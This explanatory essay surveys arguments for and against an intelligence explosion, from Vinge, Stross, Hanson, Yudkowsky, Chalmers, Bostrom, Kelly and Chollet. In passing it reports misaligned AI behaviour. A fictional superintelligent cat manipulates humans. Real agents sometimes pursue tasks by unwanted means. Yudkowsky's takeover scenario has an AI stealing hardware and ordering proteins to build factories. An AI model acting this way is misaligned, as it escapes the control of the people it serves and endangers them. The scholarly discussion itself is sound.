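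The shells around the sun end up housing what Stross calls "weakly godlike" intelligences, which are products of a very advanced society, not supernatural beings. One bulletin compares their human onlookers to tapeworms, which have about a thousand neurons against a human's hundred billion. The comparison reflects the assumption that the result of an intelligence explosion is beyond human understanding, and it works only if a gap in hardware produces the same kind of gap in comprehension. Hanson had objected in 1998 that people, unlike goldfish, can think abstractly, and he could say the same about tapeworms. The book also includes a weakly godlike intelligence that humans can deal with. It runs the refugees' city on Saturn, appears in various bodies when they want to talk to it, and gets on with them well enough.

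Humans survive to the last chapter mainly because the superintelligences stay close to their own stars. A commenter on the LessWrong post recalls the book's explanation that the superintelligences' economy moves too fast for interstellar probes to be worthwhile, since everything would have changed a billion times over by the time one arrived. The post's author does not believe this, because a single exception would be enough to put all the remaining matter under attack. If intelligence brings as much power as the rest of the story implies, the humans need a good deal of luck to survive.

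The post presented *Accelerando* as a fairly hopeful story. Stross replied in the comments that it was much less optimistic. He pointed out that most of humanity is dead by the eighth chapter. The narrator, Macx's robot cat Aineko, is really a superintelligence that looks like a pet because this makes people easier to manipulate. Even the "survivors" at the end are simulations that Aineko runs for its own reasons.

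### Vinge's signs of failure

In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) called the book one of the most interesting attempts at something "nearly impossible", a fun story about characters who are slipping beyond human understanding. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) listed it as an example of a soft takeoff, which lasts for years and has a beginning and end that people might dispute. A hard takeoff, he said, might come without obvious warning and be over in less than 100 hours. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff because it would be more like an avalanche than a social change.

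Both talks also covered ways in which the Singularity might fail to happen. Vinge put forward one of these as Murphy's answer to Moore's Law (the steady exponential improvement of computer chips). In this scenario, the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If hardware doubles in effectiveness every two years, that maximum rises by only a fixed amount every two years. Making the hardware a million times better would bring just twice the gain of making it a thousand times better. Vinge offered this as a "maybe" and gave no data for it. If it were true, it would undermine the assumption that gains do not shrink too fast from one round to the next.

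In February 2007 Vinge gave a talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* in a series on long-term thinking. He still regarded the Singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future, but he thought that a good science-fiction writer should consider the alternatives (Vinge, 2007). The novelist Bruce Sterling had been harsher when he spoke in the same series three years earlier. According to the Long Now Foundation (2004), he treated the Singularity both as a real threat and as "a fond fantasy worth cruel dismemberment".

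One plausible reason for failure, in his view, was that nobody would ever work out how to write the software. He described how this would look from outside:

- Writing software remains a branch of engineering.
- Projects that try to use the growing power of hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can disguise it.
- Large automated systems fail badly too. Human controllers occasionally steer aircraft into each other, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at once.
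- Customers stop asking for better chips that they cannot use, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's Law fails, perhaps with no physical barrier in sight.
- Research on materials stagnates, partly because it depended on each new generation of computers.

In this scenario, the feedback loop between hardware and software runs in reverse. The world would be left with superb audio-visual entertainment, huge databases that nobody could exploit properly, and no strong AI. Vinge called this outcome the "Age of Failed Dreams", the name he had already given to our era in his fiction. He pictured nerds in old people's homes in 2040, wondering where the Singularity was.

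He then sketched three futures for a world without one. In the first, the nuclear standoff between great powers returns and ends in war. In the second, a golden age, population declines peacefully, everyone becomes prosperous, and much longer lives make people care about the distant future. In the third, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He feared that repeated collapse was much more plausible than the golden age, so he recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth.

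By Vinge's own signs, the Age of Failed Dreams has not arrived as of December 2026. Demand for advanced chips is enormous, and developers who train neural networks have found ways to use as much computing power as they can buy. But the signs only test whether anyone can build strong AI. Machines could reach the human level and then improve slowly without any of these signs appearing first.

### Stross's three arguments

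Vinge questioned whether people could build such a machine, while Stross doubted that they would want to. In June 2011 Stross published *Three arguments against the singularity* on his blog to correct readers of *Accelerando* who kept writing to him on the assumption that he believed in the imminent "rapture of the nerds". His short version was "Santa Claus doesn't exist". In the longer, more careful version, he wrote that he could not prove that a human-equivalent AI would never bootstrap itself to godhood, but he guessed that "the prospects aren't good".

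Stross's main argument was that human-equivalent AI, which Vinge's route to superintelligence passes through, is unlikely. Human intelligence grew out of human bodies, and evolution kept it because it helped primates survive. A machine doesn't need that kind of intelligence, and people who have spent a lot of money on a machine want it to work. They would leave out laziness, emotional instability, the need for sleep and any motives of its own. Stross did not want his self-driving car to argue about where to go, or his robot housekeeper to spend its time watching television.

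He also raised an ethical obstacle. If conscious intelligence is what makes a human life valuable, then switching off a conscious program might be murder, and breeding generations of programs towards consciousness might be genocide. Society might therefore restrict such research as tightly as it restricts destructive research on human embryos.

Stross expected a different kind of machine, an idea he took from the novelist Karl Schroeder. Consciousness seems to be a way of modelling the internal states of a body, normally one's own, but some people with brain damage project their sense of identity onto an outside object. Engineers might therefore build an AI whose sense of self is focused on the person it serves, so that it perceives that person's needs as its own. It might harm its owner by accident, but would be no more likely to do so deliberately than most people are to shoot themselves.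 Nor would it try to raise its own intelligence, any more than a person's hand would. Stross's alternative to the Singularity was "increasingly solicitous machines" that would serve people as a hand does, rather than command them as a brain does. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) highlighted this passage.

The argument about uploading is mostly about religion. Stross accepted that uploading was not obviously impossible, but expected "a holy war to end holy wars" before it became widespread. He reasoned that if an upload is the person, there is no immortal soul, and believers' dead relatives are gone. If there is a soul, the upload is either a zombie or a soul trapped in a box away from God. Several commenters thought he underestimated how well theology adapts, and one believer replied that Christians have long been able to imagine intelligent beings without souls.

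Stross also doubted that uploads would flourish. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared an uploaded human among purpose-built AIs to someone in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. The comparison fits the fate of people under Economics 2.0, but it does not help Stross's case against superintelligence, because the dolphins stand for machines that he thought nobody would build.

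His remaining argument concerns Nick Bostrom's suggestion that we may be living in a later civilisation's computer simulation of its ancestors. Stross objected that nobody inside a simulation could test this, and suspected that beings so advanced would not bother simulating ancestors as primitive as us. This argument has little bearing on whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

### The replies, and AI products in 2026

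Robin Hanson answered in *Stross on Singularity* (2011) that the post was "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". Hanson himself did not believe in runaway self-improvement, and Stross had linked approvingly to his doubts. But he complained that Stross had not made clear how much he disagreed with anyone. Hanson thought most thoughtful people who expected a singularity would accept that designers would make AI solicitous and leave out human failings. Accepting this leaves open when AI will arrive, how fast it will improve, whether the improvement will be concentrated in one place and how fast the economy will grow as a result.

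Hanson pointed out that even if only a tiny fraction of our descendants simulate their ancestors, there could still be many simulated people. If we have 10<sup>20</sup> descendants and one in a million simulates a single ancestor, there will be 10<sup>14</sup> simulated people, about a thousand for every human who has ever lived.

One commenter on Stross's blog pointed out a more basic gap in his main argument, which was that he had considered only AI on a human template and had not addressed whether self-improving AI was possible in general. People may not want a machine that sulks and sleeps, but this does not show that they cannot build one that far surpasses them at engineering. Good's argument requires only the engineering ability, which people would pay for. A machine also does not have to care about itself to seek improvement. If it cares only about serving its owner, and could do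 that better by being more capable, it has a reason to improve itself.

Another commenter said he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build a machine with a self tomorrow if they could, "and damn the consequences". Stross made a better argument, about difficulty rather than demand, in his reply to the first commenter. That commenter also suspected that self-improvement was much harder than it sounds, since a machine would have to change itself rapidly without breaking and without any model to copy. Stross agreed, and added that the human brain might be too closely fitted to its evolved purpose for anyone to improve it easily.

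Much of his forecast about products has held up. The AI systems that companies sell in 2026 are mostly assistants, which developers train to be helpful. They understand ordinary language and hints, and they do what users ask without step-by-step instructions. Driverless taxis go where their passengers tell them to. Companies have shown little interest in selling machines with human weaknesses.

Stross was wrong to think that serving people would keep machines from improving machines. Writing software and doing research are services too, and customers want them badly. The assistants that answer everyday questions now also do a growing share of AI research, which helps build their successors. Leaving out human motives hasn't made the machines entirely obedient either, since AI agents sometimes pursue a task by means their users never wanted. The forecast about incentives did even worse. In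 *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, a later post that first appeared on Stross's blog, Naam argued that very little work on strong AI was going on because nobody had a reason to do it. Several of the world's richest companies are now openly trying to build it.

Stross's firmest prediction was that there would be no takeoff, fast or slow, but he held it less firmly than the post suggests. He wrote in the comments that he was "not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen" and was just deathly tired of its cheerleaders, as Hanson's readers noticed. He later grew more hostile, complaining that technologists were treating fiction like his as a plan, and in his comments on the LessWrong post he dismissed current AI as a "hype bubble".

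## The argument set out in premises, 2008 to 2014

Before Hanson criticised Stross's post in 2011, he had already worked hard to identify where he disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The two had debated the intelligence explosion in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects these posts, along with guest contributions by James Miller and Carl Shulman and the transcript of Hanson and Yudkowsky's in-person debate in 2011. In the few years after the blog posts, the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom broke the scenario into separate steps, so that a critic could say which one fails.

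### Hanson and Yudkowsky on where the speedup happens

Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected machines to overtake people and growth to speed up. Yudkowsky expected one AI project to gain a few deep insights, pass a threshold and pull far ahead of everyone else within weeks or even hours, a scenario the two called "foom". Hanson instead expected many small innovations from many firms across the economy, with no project far ahead of the rest.

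Hanson's analogies were the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. In those revolutions, each invention gave people a starting point for the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Hanson had estimated that the world economy took 224,000 years to double in the hunter-gatherer age, 909 years in the farming age and 6.3 years in the industrial age. Another change of similar size would reduce the doubling time to about two weeks. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) cites an earlier forecast by Hanson of a doubling time between a month and a year. Hanson's scenario is therefore gradual only in comparison with Yudkowsky's. An economy that doubled every few months would be unlike anything in history, but the wealth of everyone who owned part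 of it would grow with it.

Yudkowsky replied that human brains had stayed the same throughout these revolutions. Farmers could reinvest a good harvest in more farmland, and manufacturers could reinvest profits in more factories, but nobody could reinvest in a larger or faster brain. An AI could, so he thought it should grow much faster than anything in the human record.

Yudkowsky also based an argument on the speed of thought. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so it should be physically possible to think a million times faster than people do. In about 21 hours, minds that fast could do as much thinking as a person could in the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing. Yudkowsky thought it absurd to predict that they would still need eighteen months to produce each new generation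 of computer chips. This is a good reason not to assume that chips would keep improving at the old rate. It is less help in predicting the new rate, because the calculation covers only thinking that does not have to wait for the outside world, and making chips involves a lot of waiting.

Yudkowsky's own analogy was human evolution. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he noted that people and chimpanzees share 95% of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago, yet differ enormously in ability. He guessed that one improvement had led to another, for example that getting better at modelling other minds had led to getting better at modelling one's own. He later added that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If minds became steeply harder to improve as they approached the human level,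 he would have expected the last stretch to take far longer. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

The same history also fits Hanson's view. Much of what people can do and chimpanzees can't comes from language, teaching and tools. These may have required a human brain, but countless people improved them a little at a time. Some of the blog's readers complained that Yudkowsky was ignoring this cultural evolution.

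According to *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 post for an online reading group, Hanson replied by asking why the explosion argument didn't apply to recursive tools of the kind Douglas Engelbart had proposed. Engelbart, a computer pioneer, proposed using computers to build better tools, which would help people build better tools still. A comment under the post *Recursion Magic* made a similar point. Many inventions widen the range of things that people can change, which ought to speed up all further invention, but the growth rate has very rarely changed. The commenter asked why only changes to the mind should count as "recursive".

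*Superintelligence 6* offers a partial answer with an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's own staff benefit too, but they spend only about 0.5% of their working hours searching the web. The improvement therefore saves them 0.05% of their time, and they will finish the next one 1.0005 times as fast. Google would need nearly 1,400 such improvements before its staff worked twice as fast, compared with eight if each improvement made every part of their work 10% faster.

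Engelbart's tools, like the search engine, sped up a small part of the work of making the next tools. An AI that did AI research would speed up most of that work. But even a research team that does its own thinking depends on the rest of the world for chips, electricity, software and ideas. Yudkowsky expected one project to become able to supply most of what it needed to improve itself, and Hanson did not. Neither could settle the disagreement with historical analogies, because each could choose the ones that supported his view.

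### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers took a different approach. He wrote the argument out as premises so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive before too long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" to mean superintelligence. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. He chose these periods to be conservative and thought the later steps might well take only years. As written, the conclusion would still be true if superintelligence arrived after two centuries of steady progress, which is not what Good or Vinge had in mind.

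Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster. Some philosophers reply that a machine that behaved intelligently might still understand nothing. Chalmers avoids that dispute by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

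The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children, the standard way of producing human-level intelligence, is not extendible, because, as he points out, better sex does not lead to more intelligent babies. Simulating a brain is not obviously extendible either, because a perfect copy of a human brain is only as intelligent as the original. But if people created an AI by writing a program, training it on data or using artificial evolution, they could keep improving the program, the learning method or the evolutionary process.

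The argument depends heavily on the word "easily". A method might bring its users to the human level and then require ten times the resources for each further gain. Chalmers considers the possibility that humans are at or near a limit, and finds it implausible that evolution stopped just there. That seems right, but further gains could be very difficult even if no limit is near.

The third premise contains the intelligence explosion. Chalmers calls the first AI+ "AI<sub>1</sub>" and its creator "AI<sub>0</sub>". If AI<sub>1</sub> can create an AI<sub>2</sub> that exceeds it in intelligence by at least as much as it exceeds AI<sub>0</sub>, and each later system can do the same, then by mathematical induction the series will eventually reach superintelligence. This requires each system to be able to repeat its creator's feat. Chalmers bases that claim on what he calls the proportionality thesis,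 which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. For readers who doubt that intelligence has a single scale, he shows that the argument also works with a narrower ability, such as programming.

The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

### Why the loop is not enough

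Chalmers saw that his thesis could fail even if every machine succeeded in building a better one. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 1. Later machines could improve by a steady 10% per generation, or by gains that halve each time: 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. In the last column, the gains shrink more slowly, from 10% to a half of 10%, then a third, a quarter and so on.

| Generation | 10% every time | Gain halves each time | Gain is 10% divided by the generation number |
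|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |

With steady gains, ability grows without limit and passes a hundred times the starting level in the forty-ninth generation. With halving gains, it levels off at about 1.21 times the starting level. In the last column, ability also grows without limit, but it takes about 620 generations to reach double the starting level. In all three columns, each machine builds a better one, so that loop alone is not enough to produce an explosion.

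Steady gains don't settle the timing either, because the table counts generations, not years. Forty-nine generations would take less than a year at one week each, but almost a century at two years each. To justify "soon after", Chalmers also assumes that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than a brain.

Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles, meaning ways that gains in ability might fail to produce further gains. He still thought a 10% gain in ability was more likely to lead to a further gain of more than 10% than to a smaller one, because small differences in ability between people seem to make large differences to what they design. Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. This shows that a little more ability can lead to a far better product, but not that the product will be far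 better at designing its own successor, since Turing's computers did not go on to design better computers. Thorstad later attacked the growth assumptions of both Chalmers and Bostrom.

### What Chalmers allows to stop it

Chalmers attaches the words "absent defeaters" to every premise and to the conclusion. A defeater is anything that prevents people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. He divides defeaters into unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources, and lack of motivation. For example, people might decide to ban the research, or machines might not want successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they were intelligent enough to see that a successor would be against their interests.

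Chalmers thought lack of motivation was the most likely thing to prevent an explosion. As one example, he discussed with cadets and staff at the US Military Academy at West Point whether the American government might try to stop the research. The consensus was that it would not, because a ban would only make it more likely that a foreign power succeeded first. Vinge had made the same argument in 1993. Chalmers also considered a single AI+ that greatly valued creating still better AI. If it were the first AI+, the reluctance of others would not matter, but if it came later, other machines of similar ability might hold it back.

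Shortages are harder to classify under this scheme. If a machine knows how to design a better successor but can't get the chips to train it, it is unclear whether something has prevented it from using its ability or whether it never had the ability. Chalmers admits in a footnote that the line is blurry and says that it doesn't matter much for his purposes. But it matters a great deal for forecasting, because if shortages count as defeaters, his argument could be sound even in a world where chips and electricity always run short and no explosion ever happens.

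Chalmers also allows that one ability might grow explosively without improving others much. A machine could become extremely good at programming and no better at science, war or making peace. He suspects that enough abilities would increase together to make an explosion interesting, but calls the extent to which they would do so an open question.

### Yudkowsky's nuclear pile

Chalmers showed that the argument depends on the size of the return from each generation. In 2013, Yudkowsky made this return a research problem, asking how much additional thinking a system gains when it uses its thinking to get better at thinking. He had already compared this loop of self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, and now he described a specific reactor, the uranium pile that Enrico Fermi's team started in a rackets court at the University of Chicago in December 1942.

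Each neutron in Fermi's pile led on average to 1.0006 new ones, just above the threshold of one for growth. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the further breakdown of the fission products, and without them the reaction would have died away. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. So two reactors with the same return per neutron can grow at very different speeds, depending on how long each generation takes.

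Fermi was safe because he understood the physics and had worked out beforehand that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Someone who had only watched the neutron count and assumed it would keep behaving as before could have caused a disaster. Yudkowsky wanted a similar understanding of minds but admitted that nobody was close to having one. He hoped only for a rough answer about which side of the threshold a self-improving AI would be on.

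Yudkowsky described three possible answers. In the "intelligence fizzle", results rise only with the logarithm of effort. If a million units of thinking produce a gain of 6 units, the logarithm of a million, and the machine reinvests those 6 units, the gain rises only to about 6.000003, so self-improvement achieves practically nothing. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would do only slightly more than one. In the "intelligence combustion", returns are a little above the threshold, and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. In the "intelligence explosion", one system improves itself on hardware it can rent or steal, works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email and uses them to build tiny factories. This scenario depends at least as much on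 the absence of delays as on high returns.

The evidence is mixed. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power for each steady gain in playing strength, which suggests that an intelligence explosion would peter out. But better software can achieve much more than faster hardware alone. IBM's Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated 3,202 on roughly a fifth of the computing power. Yudkowsky concluded that no single law of growth covered all such cases, and that forecasters should not simply pick the one they liked best. He wanted each side to specify a curve for how difficulty rises with progress, then check whether it also fitted the past.

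Yudkowsky's best argument applied this test to computer chips. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion to fizzle has to suppose that each improvement is much harder than the last. But if chips had become harder to improve that quickly, human engineers, whose brains never got faster, should not have been able to make the decades of exponential progress they did. The obvious objection is that Intel kept spending exponentially more money and researcher-hours on the problem. Yudkowsky answered that chip performance had grown faster than the investment. If so, returns on chips were good while the industry kept growing, which rules out the most pessimistic return curves for chip design. It leaves open whether returns on ideas for better AI are nearly as good.

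### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) condensed the problem into one line:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort can come from the system itself, the project building it, or the rest of the world. When the system contributes more than the other two together, it has reached what Bostrom calls the "crossover". Any gain in its intelligence then adds substantially to the effort behind the next gain.

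The result depends on how recalcitrance changes. If it stays constant and the system does all the work of improving itself, intelligence grows exponentially. If it falls as the system becomes more intelligent, growth is faster still. In Bostrom's model of this case, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out, and intelligence grows by the same amount every year.

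Bostrom discusses the possibility that recalcitrance rises, although Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, raised it as an objection and wrote that Bostrom never mentions it. Bostrom claims that a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance rose moderately, provided that effort rose fast enough. But if the system is the only source of effort, even a moderate rise in recalcitrance ends exponential growth. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence, for instance, intelligence grows only with the square of time. That could still be fast in practice, but only if progress was fast at the start.

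Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be high for most ways of improving human intelligence. Better diets help only people who lack one, and genetically enhanced children still have to grow up. For machines near the human level he expected it to be low, mainly because he thought they might have large reserves to draw on:

- The program might run on cheap hardware. A system that ran on a personal computer could expand a thousandfold for about a million dollars.
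- The system might not yet have read much. A machine with a ten-year-old's understanding and a computer's reading speed could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks.
- One key insight might be missing. If everything else was ready when somebody found it, the machine could jump from well below the human level to well above it.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why any of these reserves would still be untapped. The commenter argued that developers use every source of improvement they can find, so a machine that could read very fast would already have read most of the internet before reaching the human level. The commenter added that such gains come only once. A late insight is possible, but large projects rarely depend on one, and people could make the same argument about any technology.

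Bostrom's other reason was that effort would rise. Work on AI would attract more money and researchers as a machine neared the human level, and eventually the machine would do most of the work. *Superintelligence 6* tested the effect of money in the case of renewable energy. Government funding rose sharply around 1980 in response to the oil crisis, but measures of technical progress changed surprisingly little. One case proves little, but it suggests that more spending may not mean more effective effort, which is what the rule counts.

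The model that reaches infinity assumes falling recalcitrance. Bostrom gets this by supposing that roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, about as fast as computers had been improving. If effort stays the same while the gains get larger, the task must be getting easier. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that in industries with exponentially falling costs, production has also grown exponentially, so accelerating progress may reflect increasing effort. Past improvement in computers is therefore poor evidence for falling recalcitrance.

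To predict anything, Bostrom's rule needs a unit of intelligence in which "twice as much" means something, and a unit of effort that can add up the work of engineers, AI systems and the outside world. Most importantly, it needs a measure of recalcitrance that is independent of the other two. Bostrom points out that one could calculate recalcitrance from the effort and the rate of improvement. But anyone who does that can fit the rule to any history, since they can attribute slow progress to high recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6* calls the equation "true by definition". To make a forecast, researchers would have to estimate how recalcitrance changed over one period and then show that the same pattern held in the next. They would also need to know how close the system was to the crossover. Bostrom described his rule as only qualitative and offered none of these measurements. He concluded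 that a fast or moderate takeoff looked more likely but that he could not exclude a slow one.

Benthall tried to estimate recalcitrance for one ability, prediction. A system that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better assumptions, but it can only choose them intelligently by learning from evidence. It can also collect more and better data, which means dealing with the outside world. Benthall concluded that a system cannot improve its predictions very far by rewriting itself. But the limits on accuracy and speed don't show that the improvement would be small, because a machine might start very far below them. The point about data is stronger, and resembles Max More's objection of 1998 that even a very fast mind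 has to wait for the results of experiments.

### Trained models in place of self-editing programs

The machine in these arguments is usually a program that improves its own source code and runs the new version. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky predicted a sudden jump when an AI understands "how to do AI theory". A commenter objected that he was imagining a mind "written in the code". The commenter suspected that a real AI's code would be fairly small and already well optimised, and that its mind would come from some process of learning.

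The large AI models of the 2020s fit the commenter's description. The software that trains a neural network is short compared with the network, whose abilities lie in billions of numbers. Nobody wrote those numbers, and neither the developers nor the model can read them like a program. A model can help improve AI by doing the work human researchers do, such as proposing a change to the training method, writing the code and running the tests. But a substantially better model usually requires more training.

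Chalmers's second premise still looks sound after this change. He doubted that direct programming would be the route to AI and listed machine learning among the extendible methods, and developers have repeatedly produced more capable models by training them with more data, more computing power and better techniques. It is less clear that they can keep doing this easily, since the cost has risen steeply.

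Bostrom's argument from untapped reserves has held up less well. Developers had trained models on much of the internet long before anyone compared those models with human experts, as the commenter on *Superintelligence 6* expected, and the leading developers already use as much computing power as they can buy. One reserve remains, because the computers that trained a model can then run many copies of it. A late, decisive insight is still possible, though nobody can plan on one.

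There has been no clear jump of the kind Yudkowsky expected either. Models began to help with AI research while they were still much worse at it than their developers, and their share of the work has grown gradually. This is closer to what Hanson expected, and so far no project has left all the others far behind. But Yudkowsky later wrote that deep learning had become general much faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied.

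The proportionality thesis can apply to a whole laboratory of people and models as well as to a single program that edits its own code. Ord uses the idea of recursive self-improvement in this broader sense. The laboratory still has to get a large enough return from each generation and wait for each one to finish training. In the comparison with Fermi's pile, gains that require a new training run are like the delayed neutrons, and gains that take effect at once, such as better software for coordinating many copies of a model, are like the prompt ones. Nobody has shown that the immediate gains could sustain self-improvement by themselves.

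## Whether a general superintelligence is a coherent idea, 2010 to 2026

Chalmers and Bostrom treated intelligence as a quantity that a machine could have more of, and asked how fast it would grow. Some critics argue that intelligence is not a single quantity, so "far more intelligent than people" does not describe anything that anyone could build.

### Whether minds form a ladder

The writer Kevin Kelly (2017) objected to treating intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, that rises from small animals to geniuses and beyond. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly concluded that minds differ along many dimensions and that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

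Kelly also argued from engineering that every design involves trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one. Two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, machines as a class outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expected hundreds of new kinds of artificial mind, with no single one better than people at everything, and called this "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion". The Cambrian explosion was the burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago.

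*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's technology-policy centre (CITP), found these arguments unconvincing and called it almost certain that machines would eventually surpass people. One can compare two minds without a single scale of intelligence. If a machine does at least as well as a person at every task and much better at most, it is ahead however the tasks are weighted. The comparison becomes unclear only when each is better at something. The many dimensions of intelligence therefore make superintelligence harder to achieve, but the idea is still meaningful.

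The argument from trade-offs is better, but it applies to designs of similar size and cost. A much larger system can beat small specialised ones at several jobs, and a general system can use a calculator when it needs one. A single leading model in 2026 can write software, translate and prove theorems, although Kelly predicted that none of the new minds would be general-purpose.

### Chollet's octopus and Yudkowsky's coins

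François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, reached a similar conclusion in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He thought intelligence made sense only in relation to a specific problem, such as being an octopus or being a human. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

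Chollet relied partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied with an example about coins. Suppose that someone has seen M heads and N tails and knows nothing else about the coin. A rule named after the mathematician Laplace gives the chance of heads on the next flip:

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

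After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at about two thirds. A cruder method that always answers 73% does slightly better if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, but it gives the same answer for every other coin. A person can do better than Laplace's rule on a sequence that keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. The rule only counts, so it would settle on one third, while the person would notice the pattern and predict nearly every flip.

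Averaged over all possible sequences, the three methods are equally useless, because most possible sequences have no pattern to find. The real world does have patterns. An electron has the same charge on the Moon as on Earth, which is one reason that what people had learned on Earth still applied when they went there. A method is more general if it can handle more real-world problems. This definition allows comparisons between methods as different as these, though it doesn't put a number on generality.

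Chollet's claim that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture is harder to answer. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and he pointed out that children who grow up in the wild never fully acquire language. He concluded that nobody can make a mind arbitrarily more intelligent by improving the brain alone, just as nobody can raise a factory's output by speeding up one conveyor belt.

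Yudkowsky agreed that every mind needs some experience but denied that it must need a lot. He argued that human children always grow up among people, so evolution had no reason to produce a brain that could develop without them. He pointed to Go, which people learn from stronger players and from a huge stock of recorded games. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero used neither, but after three days of playing against itself it had surpassed everything people had learned about the game.

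Go is an unusually favourable case, because a program can play millions of games inside a computer and the rules decide who won. A machine can't learn chemistry that way. The large language models that followed partly support both men's views. They needed an enormous amount of human culture, as Chollet would expect, but they learned most of it from text, without a body or a childhood.

### What a ranking leaves open

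Even if everyone agreed on how to rank minds, they would still have no scale for measuring the differences between them, as Ord's example of chess ratings shows. Each 400-point gain on the Elo scale multiplies the odds of winning by ten. The table, which ignores draws, shows a program that gains 400 points each period while its opponent stays at 2,000.

| Period | Elo rating | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
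|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 3 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The same progress is linear in the second column, is exponential in the third, and has almost stopped in the last. All three columns rank the program's versions in the same order. Kelly had asked AI experts for evidence that intelligence was growing exponentially, and they agreed that nobody had a way to measure intelligence.

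The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, called the problem of measuring intelligence a quibble and assumed that some reasonable scale existed. The problem is more serious for anyone who claims that each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last, because the figure means nothing until someone chooses a scale. Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, which would mean dividing what a system can do by the data and computing power it needed. Measuring intelligence this way could change which systems rank highest, as well as the scale.

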